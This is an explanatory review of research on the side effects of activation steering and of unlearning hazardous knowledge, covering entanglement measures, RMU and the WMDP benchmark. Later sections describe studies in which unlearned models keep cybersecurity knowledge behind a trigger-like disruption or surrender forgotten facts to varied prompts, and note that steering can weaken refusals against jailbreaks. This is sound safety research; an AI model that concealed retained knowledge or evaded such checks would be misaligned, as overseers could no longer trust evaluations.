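Another approach is to leave most prompts unsteered. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues steer only on inputs classified as potentially problematic. Siu and colleagues tested a version of this *conditional steering* that steers when the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and a reference direction passes a threshold.

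For hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective setting and added only a little entanglement compared with the filter. It did worse for bias because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions the researchers had used to set the threshold, so the method steered the model when it shouldn't have. Some damage remained even where the method otherwise worked. Llama was still far more explicitly biased and less moral after conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination.

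The benefit of conditional steering depends on how well the condition separates prompts. Suppose steering lowers a model's morality score by 8 points wherever it is active. If the condition wrongly activates it on a tenth of moral questions, the average score falls by only 0.8 points, but the score on that tenth still falls by 8. For the developer with the pathogen problem, conditional steering could protect lessons on poetry or algebra almost completely. It would do much less for an immunology lesson that mentions viruses, because that lesson would probably meet the condition too.

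### Changing the direction itself

A developer can also try to find a direction with fewer side effects. Ong and colleagues cite *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) among methods that measure or reduce such effects during steering. The simplest change is to delete the vector's component along the direction of the concept to be protected, which makes the vector perpendicular to that direction. Suppose a developer steers for honesty and protects caution in this way. If the honesty and caution directions have a cosine of 0.6, the corrected vector moves the honesty reading only 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 times as far as the original did. Restoring the full effect means multiplying the corrected vector by about 1.56, which makes it 1.25 times as long as the original. The caution reading at that layer then stays the same, but the activation moves further overall,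 and other concepts may move with it.

The protection may not last through later layers either. According to Ong and colleagues, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) found that making steering vectors perpendicular doesn't eliminate interference between behaviours. Likewise, in the two-number example above, steering for honesty raises caution by 0.5 even though the honesty and caution directions are already perpendicular.

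In that example, the vector (0.9, −0.5) would avoid the side effect. The later layers turn it into a caution reading of 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0 and an honesty reading of 0.87. A developer who accepted only vectors perpendicular to the caution direction would reject it. Ong and colleagues use their matrix W to forecast side effects, not to remove them. Because W is only a linear approximation, a vector designed with it would still need testing on a real model.

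### Prompts as an alternative, and what to test

Developers can prompt a model for the behavior they want instead of changing its activations, but prompts also have side effects. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested prompts that asked models to make a text harder to read but didn't mention formality. The models also made the text more formal, and using newer or larger models did not meaningfully reduce the overall error. Fine-tuning can have even broader side effects. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on a narrow fault makes it misbehave in other areas.

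Whichever method they choose, developers need to test the steered model. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends reporting results on small versions of common benchmarks and the change in perplexity on high-quality text. These tests detect general damage, such as lost knowledge or broken grammar. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish general damage from damage to related behaviours and damage that appears only under attack. For example, a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones, even when a user tries to trick it.

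A fixed list of tests can only find side effects that someone thought to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding unexpected ones. The method compares the original and changed models' answers to the same prompts, looks for differences, and tests those differences statistically, with a limit on the rate of false discoveries. It compares whole answers, whereas many existing tests of personality and behaviour reduce an answer to a single word such as "Yes".

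For a developer working on safety, the most important gap is the lack of tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. In SteeringSafety, steering against hallucination or bias changed refusal by less than 1 point, but the harmful requests used to measure refusal included no jailbreak attempts. Ong and colleagues didn't use jailbreak prompts either, and they cite other studies in which steering towards harmless compliance or a particular style weakened refusals.

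## How far apart the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep lie

A developer can switch steering off if it causes damage, but unlearning changes the model's weights. The *forget set* is the text a model has to unlearn, and the *retain set* is the text whose knowledge it must keep. Unlearning usually does the most damage to *adjacent knowledge*, which is the knowledge closest in subject to the forget set, such as immunology when the forget set is about pathogens.

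Before unlearning anything, the developer can run examples of the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep through the model and measure how far apart their activations are. If the activations overlap heavily, removing the first kind of knowledge should do more damage to the second.

### From texts to clouds

To compare subjects, Wybitul and colleagues first turned each of 1,024 passages into a single point by averaging the final layer's activations over all its tokens and rescaling the average to length 1. Each subject's passages form a cloud of points in 1,024-dimensional space. Averaging removes most of the detail about individual facts, so the clouds mainly show how differently the model represents two subjects as a whole.

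The *variance entanglement score* compares the width of the clouds with the distance between them. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, define it as:

score = (V₁ + V₂) ÷ ½(m₁² + m₂²)

V₁ and V₂ are the average squared distances from the points in each cloud to that cloud's mean. m₁ and m₂ are the distances from each cloud's mean to the mean of all the points. A higher score means more entanglement.

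Suppose each cloud has one dimension, a variance of 1 and the same number of points. If their means are 2 apart, each is 1 from the overall mean, and the score is (1 + 1) ÷ ½(1 + 1) = 2. If the distance between the means doubles to 4, each is 2 from the overall mean, and the score falls to a quarter of its earlier value, (1 + 1) ÷ ½(4 + 4) = 0.5.

The score also depends on things that have little to do with entanglement. If one cloud has 14 times as many points as the other, the overall mean moves towards the larger cloud, and the score for means 2 apart falls from 2 to 1.14. Adding 100 dimensions in which both clouds have the same mean and a variance of 1 raises the score from 2 to 202, although a classifier could separate the clouds just as well as before. A developer can therefore learn little from a single score without comparing it with others measured in the same way.

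*Maximum mean discrepancy* also picks up differences in the clouds' shapes. It uses a similarity between points that is 1 when they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart:

similarity = exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

discrepancy² = average similarity within cloud 1 + average similarity within cloud 2 − 2 × average similarity between the clouds

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A common choice, according to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), is the median distance between all pairs of points. Wybitul and colleagues add up the results for five bandwidths instead.

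The *sliced Wasserstein distance* measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. In one dimension, a researcher sorts the points in each cloud, pairs them in order, and averages the squared distance within the pairs. With more dimensions, the researcher projects both clouds onto many random directions, repeats the calculation for each, and averages the results. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that the estimate stabilized by about 100 directions, even in 1,000 dimensions. Wybitul and colleagues used 512 directions.

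The table applies all three measures to the one-dimensional clouds, assuming that the points are normally distributed and the bandwidth is 1.

| Measure | Means 2 apart | Means 4 apart | More separation gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance entanglement score | 2 | 0.5 | A lower value |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, squared | 0.56 | 1.07 | A higher value, up to 1.15 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance, squared | 4 | 16 | A higher value, without limit |

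The discrepancy is already close to its maximum when the means are 4 apart, so with this bandwidth it would barely increase if they were further apart.

### Changing what the model has to forget

Zhao and colleagues tested whether entanglement makes unlearning harder in image classifiers. They kept the model the same and changed which 3,000 images it had to forget. By choosing images at different distances from the overall mean, they created forget sets with scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They then compared each unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without those images:

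result = (1 − gap on the forget set) × (1 − gap on the retain set) × (1 − gap on new images)

Each gap is the difference in accuracy between the two models. Gaps of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 give a result of 0.81, and a perfect match gives 1. Every unlearning method did worse when the forget set was more entangled. Methods that train the model to mislabel the forgotten images did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a retained image close to a mislabelled one gets the wrong label too.

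Memorisation may also be a cause, because the model had memorised the images in the more entangled forget sets more strongly, meaning that it classified them correctly more often when they were in its training data than when they were not. The average memorisation score rose from 0.08 to 0.13 to 0.39 across the three sets. Zhao and colleagues found separately that memorised images are harder for most methods to unlearn.

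The measures can also differ on how much entanglement has changed. In a second collection of images, the variance entanglement score quadrupled from the least to the most entangled set, while the maximum mean discrepancy fell by less than 0.1%.

### Six models trained on the same text

Wybitul and colleagues avoided these problems by keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same and changing the model. Their six models each have 254 million weights and were trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment served as adjacent knowledge, and everything else was the retain set.

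The models differed in how much of their training used selective gradient masking, which confines what a model learns from chosen text to a small group of weights. The researchers applied it to biology text for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps.

All three measures showed biology moving away from the retain set as this share grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the models fall into two groups more than they spread along an even scale. Biology also moved away from adjacent knowledge, by about two-thirds as much. The training treated adjacent knowledge and the retain set alike, so the distance between them should have stayed the same, but it grew slightly. The researchers suspect that the adjacent articles contain some unlabelled biology.

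They then made each model unlearn biology with three methods:

- **Weighted gradient ascent** trains the model to predict biology text worse and retained text better. It concentrates on the biology tokens that the model predicts most confidently.
- **Weight divergence regularisation** trains the model on retained text while pushing its weights away from their original values.
- **RMU** pushes the activations for biology text towards random directions.

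Each method can make a model forget more, but usually with more damage to the knowledge it should keep, so a single run is not a fair comparison between models. The researchers ran every method with four to six settings, each with five random seeds, and measured how much the prediction loss rose on biology and on retained text. From these results they drew a *retain–forget trade-off curve*, which shows the smallest rise in retained loss for each amount of forgetting. If two settings both raise the biology loss by 0.4, but one raises the retained loss by 0.04 and the other by 0.10, only the first belongs on the curve. A setting that raises the biology loss by 0.2 and the retained loss by 0.01 also belongs there, because it causes less forgetting but also less damage to retained knowledge.

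Each run stopped soon after the biology loss rose above that of a model trained without any biology, since a further rise would reflect general damage. The table compares the models at the point where their biology loss had risen by 0.4, which means they gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average.

| Method | Cost to retained knowledge in the most entangled model, relative to the most separated ones | Cost to adjacent knowledge |
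|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as high | About 4 times as high |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as high, with overlapping error ranges | Same order of models, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times as high | No clear order |

The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the trade-off curves fall into the same two groups as the separation measures. RMU's fourfold difference is between very small amounts of damage to retained text. RMU also has an exception to the pattern, since the model with 20% masking did about as well as the separated group even though its clouds were still close together.

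The results on adjacent knowledge matter most to a developer who wants a model to keep its knowledge of immunology. None of the methods trained on adjacent text, so nothing protected that knowledge directly, but separation reduced the damage fourfold under weighted gradient ascent. For RMU, the researchers think the losses were too small to reveal an order, and they don't conclude that none exists.

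Wybitul and colleagues caution that the training may have changed more than entanglement, such as where the model stores its knowledge of biology. Selective gradient masking concentrates that knowledge in a few weights, which could make it easier to remove even if the separation of the clouds had not changed. An experiment that changed the location of the knowledge but not the separation of the clouds could help distinguish the two explanations.

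A developer choosing between versions of a model trained on the same text could reasonably prefer the one whose representations of the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep are further apart. But the developer can't yet use the measures to predict how much damage to expect, because the same difference in separation mattered far more under one method than under another.

### Separating the clouds during unlearning

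Other studies have changed the unlearning method instead. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a term to existing methods that pulls each forget text towards a paraphrase of itself and pushes it away from retained texts. This lowered one unlearned model's entanglement score from 20.2 to 5.9 on questions about invented authors, and another's from 92.2 to 11.1 on news articles. Their formula leaves out the ½ in Zhao and colleagues' formula, so it gives scores half as large. An overall measure of forgetting and retained ability improved in all 25 combinations of method and test.

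The added term might have helped only by giving the model more training against the forget set. To check this, Tang and Khanna first separated the clouds, with no term that directly penalised remembering, and then ran an ordinary unlearning method. Compared with running the ordinary method alone for the same total time, this raised the overall result from 0.734 to 0.771 for one method and from 0.654 to 0.704 for another.

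This is better evidence that separation helps, but it isn't conclusive. After the first stage alone, a measure of how readily the model reproduces the forget text fell from 0.890 to 0.434. The ordinary method therefore started with a model that had more separate clouds but had also lost some of its ability to repeat that text.

Separation after unlearning can also be a bad sign. *Unmerge* (2026) considers an image classifier that has to forget trees. A classifier retrained without tree images represents them much like the classes it knows, so their activations mix with those of the other classes. Two common unlearning methods lowered accuracy on trees but left the tree activations cleanly separate from the rest, which suggests that the classifier could still recognise trees internally.

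Tang and Khanna reject the idea that an unlearned model's activations must resemble those of a retrained one. To support this, they ran a relearning test in which they trained unlearned models on 40 of the forgotten examples. With ordinary SimNPO, the model regained 53% of what it had lost within 32 training steps. Adding separation between the forgotten and retained knowledge slowed recovery for two of the three methods they tested, and with the third, the model barely recovered with or without it. In their models, at least, this separation did not make the forgotten knowledge easier to restore.

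The same measurement therefore means different things before and after unlearning. Before, distant clouds suggest that removing one subject will do less damage to the other. Afterwards, they could mean that the method has moved the knowledge to forget away from the knowledge to keep, or that the model still recognises the subject but answers differently. Relearning tests can help distinguish these cases.

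### How well connected a fact is

Cloud measures treat a subject as a whole, but some facts within it may be harder to remove than others. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measure how closely a question is tied to the rest of its subject. They built one network of people, places and things from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators. Two names are linked if they appear together in the source text. The researchers then chose the most prominent names as anchors and scored each question:

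score = sum over the names in the question of (times mentioned × 0.85^steps to the nearest anchor)

A question that mentions an anchor, a name one step away and a name two steps away, once each, scores 1 + 0.85 + 0.72 = 2.57. The score depends only on the source text and the question, so a developer can compute it without running the model.

Shah and colleagues tested two unlearning methods on four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. One method trains the model to replace the target facts with generic text. The other uses gradient ascent to make the facts less likely, with a penalty for changing the model's answers on other text. The table shows the correlation between a question's score and how much correct information the model gave.

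| Model state | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After training on generic replacements | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more easily than other facts. After gradient ascent, they were less likely to retain the well-connected ones, in both subjects and all four models. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so training against any of them damages the rest.

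To test whether connectedness causes the difference, the researchers rewrote questions to name more or fewer entities, which changed their connectedness scores. After training on generic replacements, raising the score increased correct recall from 11% to 69%. After gradient ascent, raising the score reduced recall from 13% to 4%, and lowering it for other questions increased recall from 37% to 62%.

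These rewrites are weaker evidence than they appear because they can change the clues the model gets as well as the score. One turned a sentence about Hermione protecting her friends into one that named the spell, her companions and the battle. The results of the rewriting test are also hard to reconcile with the correlations. After gradient ascent but before any rewriting, recall was 37% on the high-scoring questions and 13% on the low-scoring ones, whereas a negative correlation would lead us to expect lower recall on the high-scoring questions.

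The score is of limited use as an early warning. The correlations after gradient ascent imply that it explains about 2 to 6% of the variation in recall. Shah and colleagues also trained a predictor that combined several connection scores with the unlearning method, model size, subject and phrasing. They tested it on pairs of new questions about familiar subjects, one that the model still answered and one that it did not. The predictor ranked them correctly 83% of the time. When the researchers trained a simpler version on one subject and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 65–69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

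The score also serves a different purpose from the cloud measures. It could help the developer predict which pathogen facts will survive unlearning, but it doesn't estimate how much immunology the model will lose.

### Forecasting the damage from the texts

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tried to forecast the damage to retained knowledge directly. They took 100 forget sets from Wikipedia, covering ten topics, and unlearned each separately. They then measured how much perplexity rose on the forget set, on other text about the same topic and on text about different topics. They repeated this with three unlearning methods and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

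In every case, unlearning did less damage to knowledge further from the forget set, but still did some. With plain gradient ascent, perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B rose on average to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. *TOFU* (2024) reported the same pattern in a model that unlearned invented authors, which lost more knowledge of other invented authors than of real ones.

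Su and colleagues express the side effect as a share of the intended effect:

damage ratio = ln(perplexity rise on the other text) ÷ ln(perplexity rise on the forget set)

Each rise is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before it. A ratio of 0 means no side effect, and 1 means that perplexity rose as much on the other text as on the forget set. The averages above give about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics, so plain gradient ascent was far from precise.

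The forecast uses 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length, variety and similarity. The most useful feature was the distance between the sets' means, which also drives the variance entanglement score. For Llama, Su and colleagues compared a forecast that used only the relationship between the means with one that used every feature, testing both on topics left out of the fitting.

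| Unlearning method | Rank correlation using only the means | Rank correlation using all features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Elsewhere the paper reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL, so the forecast's accuracy is uncertain. Even with the lower correlations, the forecast would help a developer decide which subjects to test first. But fitting it requires results from dozens of completed unlearning runs, and Su and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to methods that work on activations, such as RMU.

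A more basic limit is that the features come from the texts and a separate small network that compares their meaning, not from the model that has to forget. The text features would therefore be identical for Wybitul and colleagues' six models, even though the damage differed between them. The developer could use the text features to find the subjects most at risk, including parts of immunology that nobody thought to protect, and the cloud measures to choose between models. To learn how much immunology a particular model will lose, the developer would still have to run a trial and test it.

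## What removing hazardous knowledge costs

Researchers usually test the removal of hazardous knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with the unlearning method RMU. In one of the models tested, RMU lowered the average score in ordinary subjects by one point, but the virology score fell almost to the level of guessing. Some papers from 2025 and 2026 report methods with smaller losses. Other recent studies suggest that many unlearned models still hold the hazardous knowledge, which makes a small loss in other subjects harder to interpret.

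### What WMDP asks

Publishing questions that directly test hazardous knowledge would help attackers, so WMDP tests knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions, but later studies use a version with 3,668, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cover cybersecurity and 408 cover chemistry.

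Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because a model may recall the separate facts without being able to combine them into a working plan.

### How RMU works

RMU trains a model on two kinds of text at once. For biology, the forget set consists of research papers related to the WMDP questions. The retain set is Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. The training minimises a loss with two parts:

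forget loss = average of |new activation − c·u|² over the tokens of hazardous text

retain loss = average of |new activation − original activation|² over the tokens of ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here u is a random direction of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training, c sets how far the activations should move, and α sets how strongly the method protects ordinary text. Suppose an activation has two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target for hazardous text is (6, 8). An activation of (1, 2) starts with a forget loss of 25 + 36 = 61. If training moves it to (5, 7), the loss falls to 2. Suppose the same training also shifts an activation for ordinary text by 0.1. The retain loss is only 0.01, but with α at 1,200, the value used for the model Zephyr-7B, it adds 12 to the total. Training therefore strongly discourages changes to the activations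 for ordinary text.

The method applies this loss at a single layer and changes weights only in that layer and the two before it. An earlier version pushed hazardous activations in a chosen direction, towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues found that the direction didn't matter and that the method worked by greatly increasing the activations' norm, which makes them hard for later layers to process. RMU thus disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text rather than finding and deleting the facts in its weights.

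### The cost in neighbouring subjects

Li and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three open models. They measured side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
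| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Because guessing earns 25%, the raw falls understate how much a model lost. A better measure is the share of the score above guessing that disappeared:

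share lost = (before − after) ÷ (before − 25)

For Zephyr, this gives 84% for hazardous biology, 97% for virology, 50% for computer security, 11% for college biology and 3% for MMLU as a whole. The model lost a larger share of ordinary virology than of the hazardous biology that RMU was meant to remove. MMLU results for immunology alone don't appear in the paper, but the subject is close to virology, so the developer should expect a larger loss there than in college biology.

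The average barely reflects this because virology is one of 57 subjects. If all subjects counted equally, a 26.5-point drop in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

RMU was still a large improvement on earlier methods. Of the three older methods, SCRUB was the best at removing hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr, but it left the model's hazardous biology score at 43.8% and lowered its MMLU score to 51.2%.

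Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove three harmless fields from Zephyr, and checked a related subject each time.

| Field removed | Score in that field | Related subject | Score in the related subject | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |

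Removing law lowered Zephyr's above-chance score in jurisprudence by 74%, whereas removing economics lowered its above-chance score in econometrics by 21%. Both removals were nearly complete, so the amount of forgetting doesn't explain the difference. A greater overlap between law and jurisprudence than between economics and econometrics would explain it, but nobody measured the overlap inside the model. Mathematics is harder to compare because Zephyr scored less than 10 points above chance in it before any removal.

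### How the retain set can hide damage

The retain set determines which knowledge the training protects. Li and colleagues prepared retain sets for biology and cybersecurity, but RMU worked better with Wikitext. They think that text from the same field reteaches the model some of the hazardous knowledge. With Wikitext as the retain set, the loss did very little to protect the model's knowledge of virology.

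A developer who then tests the model on the same kind of text can miss the damage. Training directly minimises the change on Wikipedia articles, so damage is least likely to appear there. Few of those articles concern viruses. If virology made up 0.5% of the test text and the prediction loss on it doubled, the average loss would rise by only about 0.5%.

Measuring activations can also miss the damage. Li and colleagues compared the length of Yi-34B's activations before and after unlearning. The length barely changed on harmless text from the hazardous fields, which they took as a sign that RMU preserved harmless knowledge. But the model's virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, possibly because exam questions about viruses resemble the forget set more than the harmless biology text does.

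A retain set from the same field seems an obvious remedy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, compared the two choices in Zephyr-7B. They report that the biology retain set shared 20.8% of single words and 5.5% of two-word sequences with the forget set. The cybersecurity figures were 27.5% and 12.3%.

The paper tests its own method, SRMU, alongside RMU and Adaptive RMU, a variant that adjusts the size of the push. Lower scores on the hazardous questions mean more apparent forgetting.

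| Method | Retain set | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 64.7% | 44.8% | 58.5% |
| RMU | General | 28.8% | 28.0% | 56.9% |
| RMU | Same field | 48.5% | 41.1% | 51.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | General | 25.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| Adaptive RMU | Same field | 49.3% | 37.7% | 51.2% |
| SRMU | General | 28.5% | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| SRMU | Same field | 38.3% | 37.1% | 52.5% |

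With the general retain set, RMU eliminated 89% of the model's above-chance score on hazardous questions, but with the same-field set it eliminated only 33%. SRMU's reduction also shrank substantially, though by less, from 93% to 57%. One term of the training loss pushed activations away while the other held similar activations in place.

More surprisingly, the same-field set also led to a larger fall in MMLU scores, even though the models forgot less. This is probably because most MMLU subjects have nothing to do with biology or cybersecurity, so a same-field retain set doesn't protect them. A mixture of general and same-field text might avoid this, but Chen and colleagues did not report one. They also didn't report virology or computer security scores separately, so their results don't show whether the same-field set preserved performance on the subjects it should have helped most.

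SRMU differs from RMU in pushing some of an activation's numbers harder than others. For each number, it compares the average size f on the forget set with the average size r on the retain set:

importance = ln(1 + f ÷ r)

SRMU then divides every importance by the largest one. Suppose one number averages 3 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and another averages 1 on both. Their importances are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 2 = 0.69, or 1 and 0.5 after the division. SRMU therefore gives the second number half the push of the first, even though the second is equally active on both sets. The method reduces the push on shared numbers but doesn't eliminate it, which is consistent with the damage that remains.

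Removing parts of SRMU shows why a WMDP score means little by itself. When Chen and colleagues pushed every number in the same direction, the average score on WMDP's hazardous questions fell to 24.3%, lower than with the full method. But MMLU also fell to 28.8%, barely above guessing. The model appeared to have forgotten the hazardous knowledge because it had lost most of its general ability to answer questions.

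### Removing features instead

RMU acts on whole texts, so it can't easily distinguish a dangerous fact in a research paper from the ordinary virology around it. A sparse autoencoder might allow more selective removal if it has separate features for the two. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using the biology questions and two small Gemma models with about 2 billion weights each.

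Changing a single biology feature could make a model fail some of the questions, with minimal side effects outside biology. This doesn't show whether the change affected other areas of biology, such as immunology. Changing several features at once removed more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could match methods that retrain the model.

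Setting the features to zero didn't work, perhaps because other parts of the activation also carried the knowledge, so the researchers had to give the features negative values. This makes the intervention less precise. For example, if a feature has a strength of 3 and another concept's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with it, setting the feature to 0 moves the other concept's reading by 0.3, while setting it to −20 moves that reading by 2.3.

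*Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that fixes features at chosen values only when a condition is met, and reports that it keeps more safe knowledge than earlier approaches. The study measured forgetting on all 1,273 biology questions and retention on a subset of MMLU. Like the full average, a score for a subset can miss damage to neighbouring subjects.

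Changing a model's features while it runs, like applying a concept eraser, leaves the knowledge in the weights. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use features to decide how to edit the weights, and report that this removes concepts more precisely and reliably. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, also use sparse autoencoders to make unlearning persist. The better precision on these tests is encouraging, but permanently changing the weights doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone, since ordinary unlearning methods also change the weights and often leave the knowledge in place.

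### Hidden or removed?

Li and colleagues tested whether RMU only hides knowledge by training linear probes to pick the right answer from the unlearned models' activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, and the researchers concluded that the method does more than mask the knowledge. But a linear probe can miss information that later layers can use, and oversized activations may be as hard for a probe to read as for the model. The researchers also noted that RMU changes only three layers and may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, and they found that RMU doesn't protect models whose weights are public.

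Shone and Dunlap examined this problem in November 2026, using publicly available models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of WMDP. Some of these models scored close to 25% on the standard test, in which a model chooses between the letters A, B, C and D. The researchers also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that in 14 of the 23 unlearned models, the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

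Guessing would put the right answer first only a quarter of the time, so these models had probably kept much of the knowledge. Some answers may be easier to pick out from their wording, which would make the models look more knowledgeable than they are. The other nine models may also have kept the knowledge, because a different test might still find it.

The study found two broad patterns. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupts the internal processing, somewhat like a hidden trigger. In others, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers, but another answer replaces it near the end. According to 凤凰网, gradient ascent and NPO, two methods from the previous section, belong to the second group. The methods with the lowest scores on WMDP, the standard test, tended to belong to the first. A developer who chose the model with the lowest score could therefore end up with one of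 the models in which the knowledge is best hidden.

A trigger that responds to a topic would also help explain the damage to related subjects. An ordinary question about computer security uses much of the same vocabulary as a hazardous one, so it could set off the same disruption. The damage would then come partly from how the method hides knowledge, not only from facts the two subjects share. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

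Tests outside cybersecurity suggest the same thing. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), from Microsoft Research, describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten information, but varied questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't describe a typical unlearned model.

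### Side effects per unit of knowledge removed

If a method hides knowledge instead of removing it, we can learn little from its side effects about how much damage removal would do. A method that only stopped a model from choosing the right letter could lower its WMDP score to 25% without harming its knowledge of immunology at all. The method would look perfectly precise even though it had removed no hazardous knowledge.

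The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score on hazardous questions from 65% to 30% and its immunology score by 2 points. The model appears to lose 2 ÷ 35, or about 0.06, points of immunology for each point of hazardous knowledge removed. If the model still scores 58% on the hazardous questions under a stricter test, the method has removed only 7 points, and the loss is 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29, which is five times as high. A method that removed all 35 points and lowered the immunology score by 5 would be more precise, because it would lose only about 0.14 per point.

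This also limits what we can learn about entanglement from unlearning results. Wybitul and colleagues counted a rise in prediction loss on biology text as forgetting, but loss can also rise when the knowledge is suppressed and still in the model. Their finding that separated models are damaged less may still hold when the knowledge is actually removed, but their measurements can't confirm it.

Unlearning can also hide some of the knowledge it appears to remove as a side effect. Zephyr's score of 25.9% in virology doesn't prove that RMU destroyed its knowledge of the subject, since the model may still have knowledge that it can't use. The result is equally bad for a student asking about viruses, but the difference is crucial for a researcher who wants to know whether two subjects share weights, because a topic trigger could block both subjects even if they shared no weights.

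Developers should measure forgetting with several question formats and use the highest remaining score. To measure side effects, they should test each neighbouring subject separately, using the same formats. Otherwise, a lower score in immunology may reflect difficulty with the format rather than lost knowledge.

### Rebuilding danger from harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues argue that a model can rebuild a dangerous ability from the harmless knowledge it keeps. If so, removing all the hazardous knowledge may not be enough. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove some of the harmless knowledge too.

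Removing hazardous knowledge does less damage to a model's other abilities when the dangerous ability depends on knowledge with few harmless uses. Li and colleagues designed parts of WMDP with this in mind. A cyberweapon, for example, needs several components, so removing knowledge of one should make the whole weapon harder to build. Among components with both offensive and defensive uses, they wrote questions about the mainly offensive ones. They argue that a model could lose its knowledge of historical biological weapons programmes without becoming much worse at general biology or at developing countermeasures. They are less optimistic about cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

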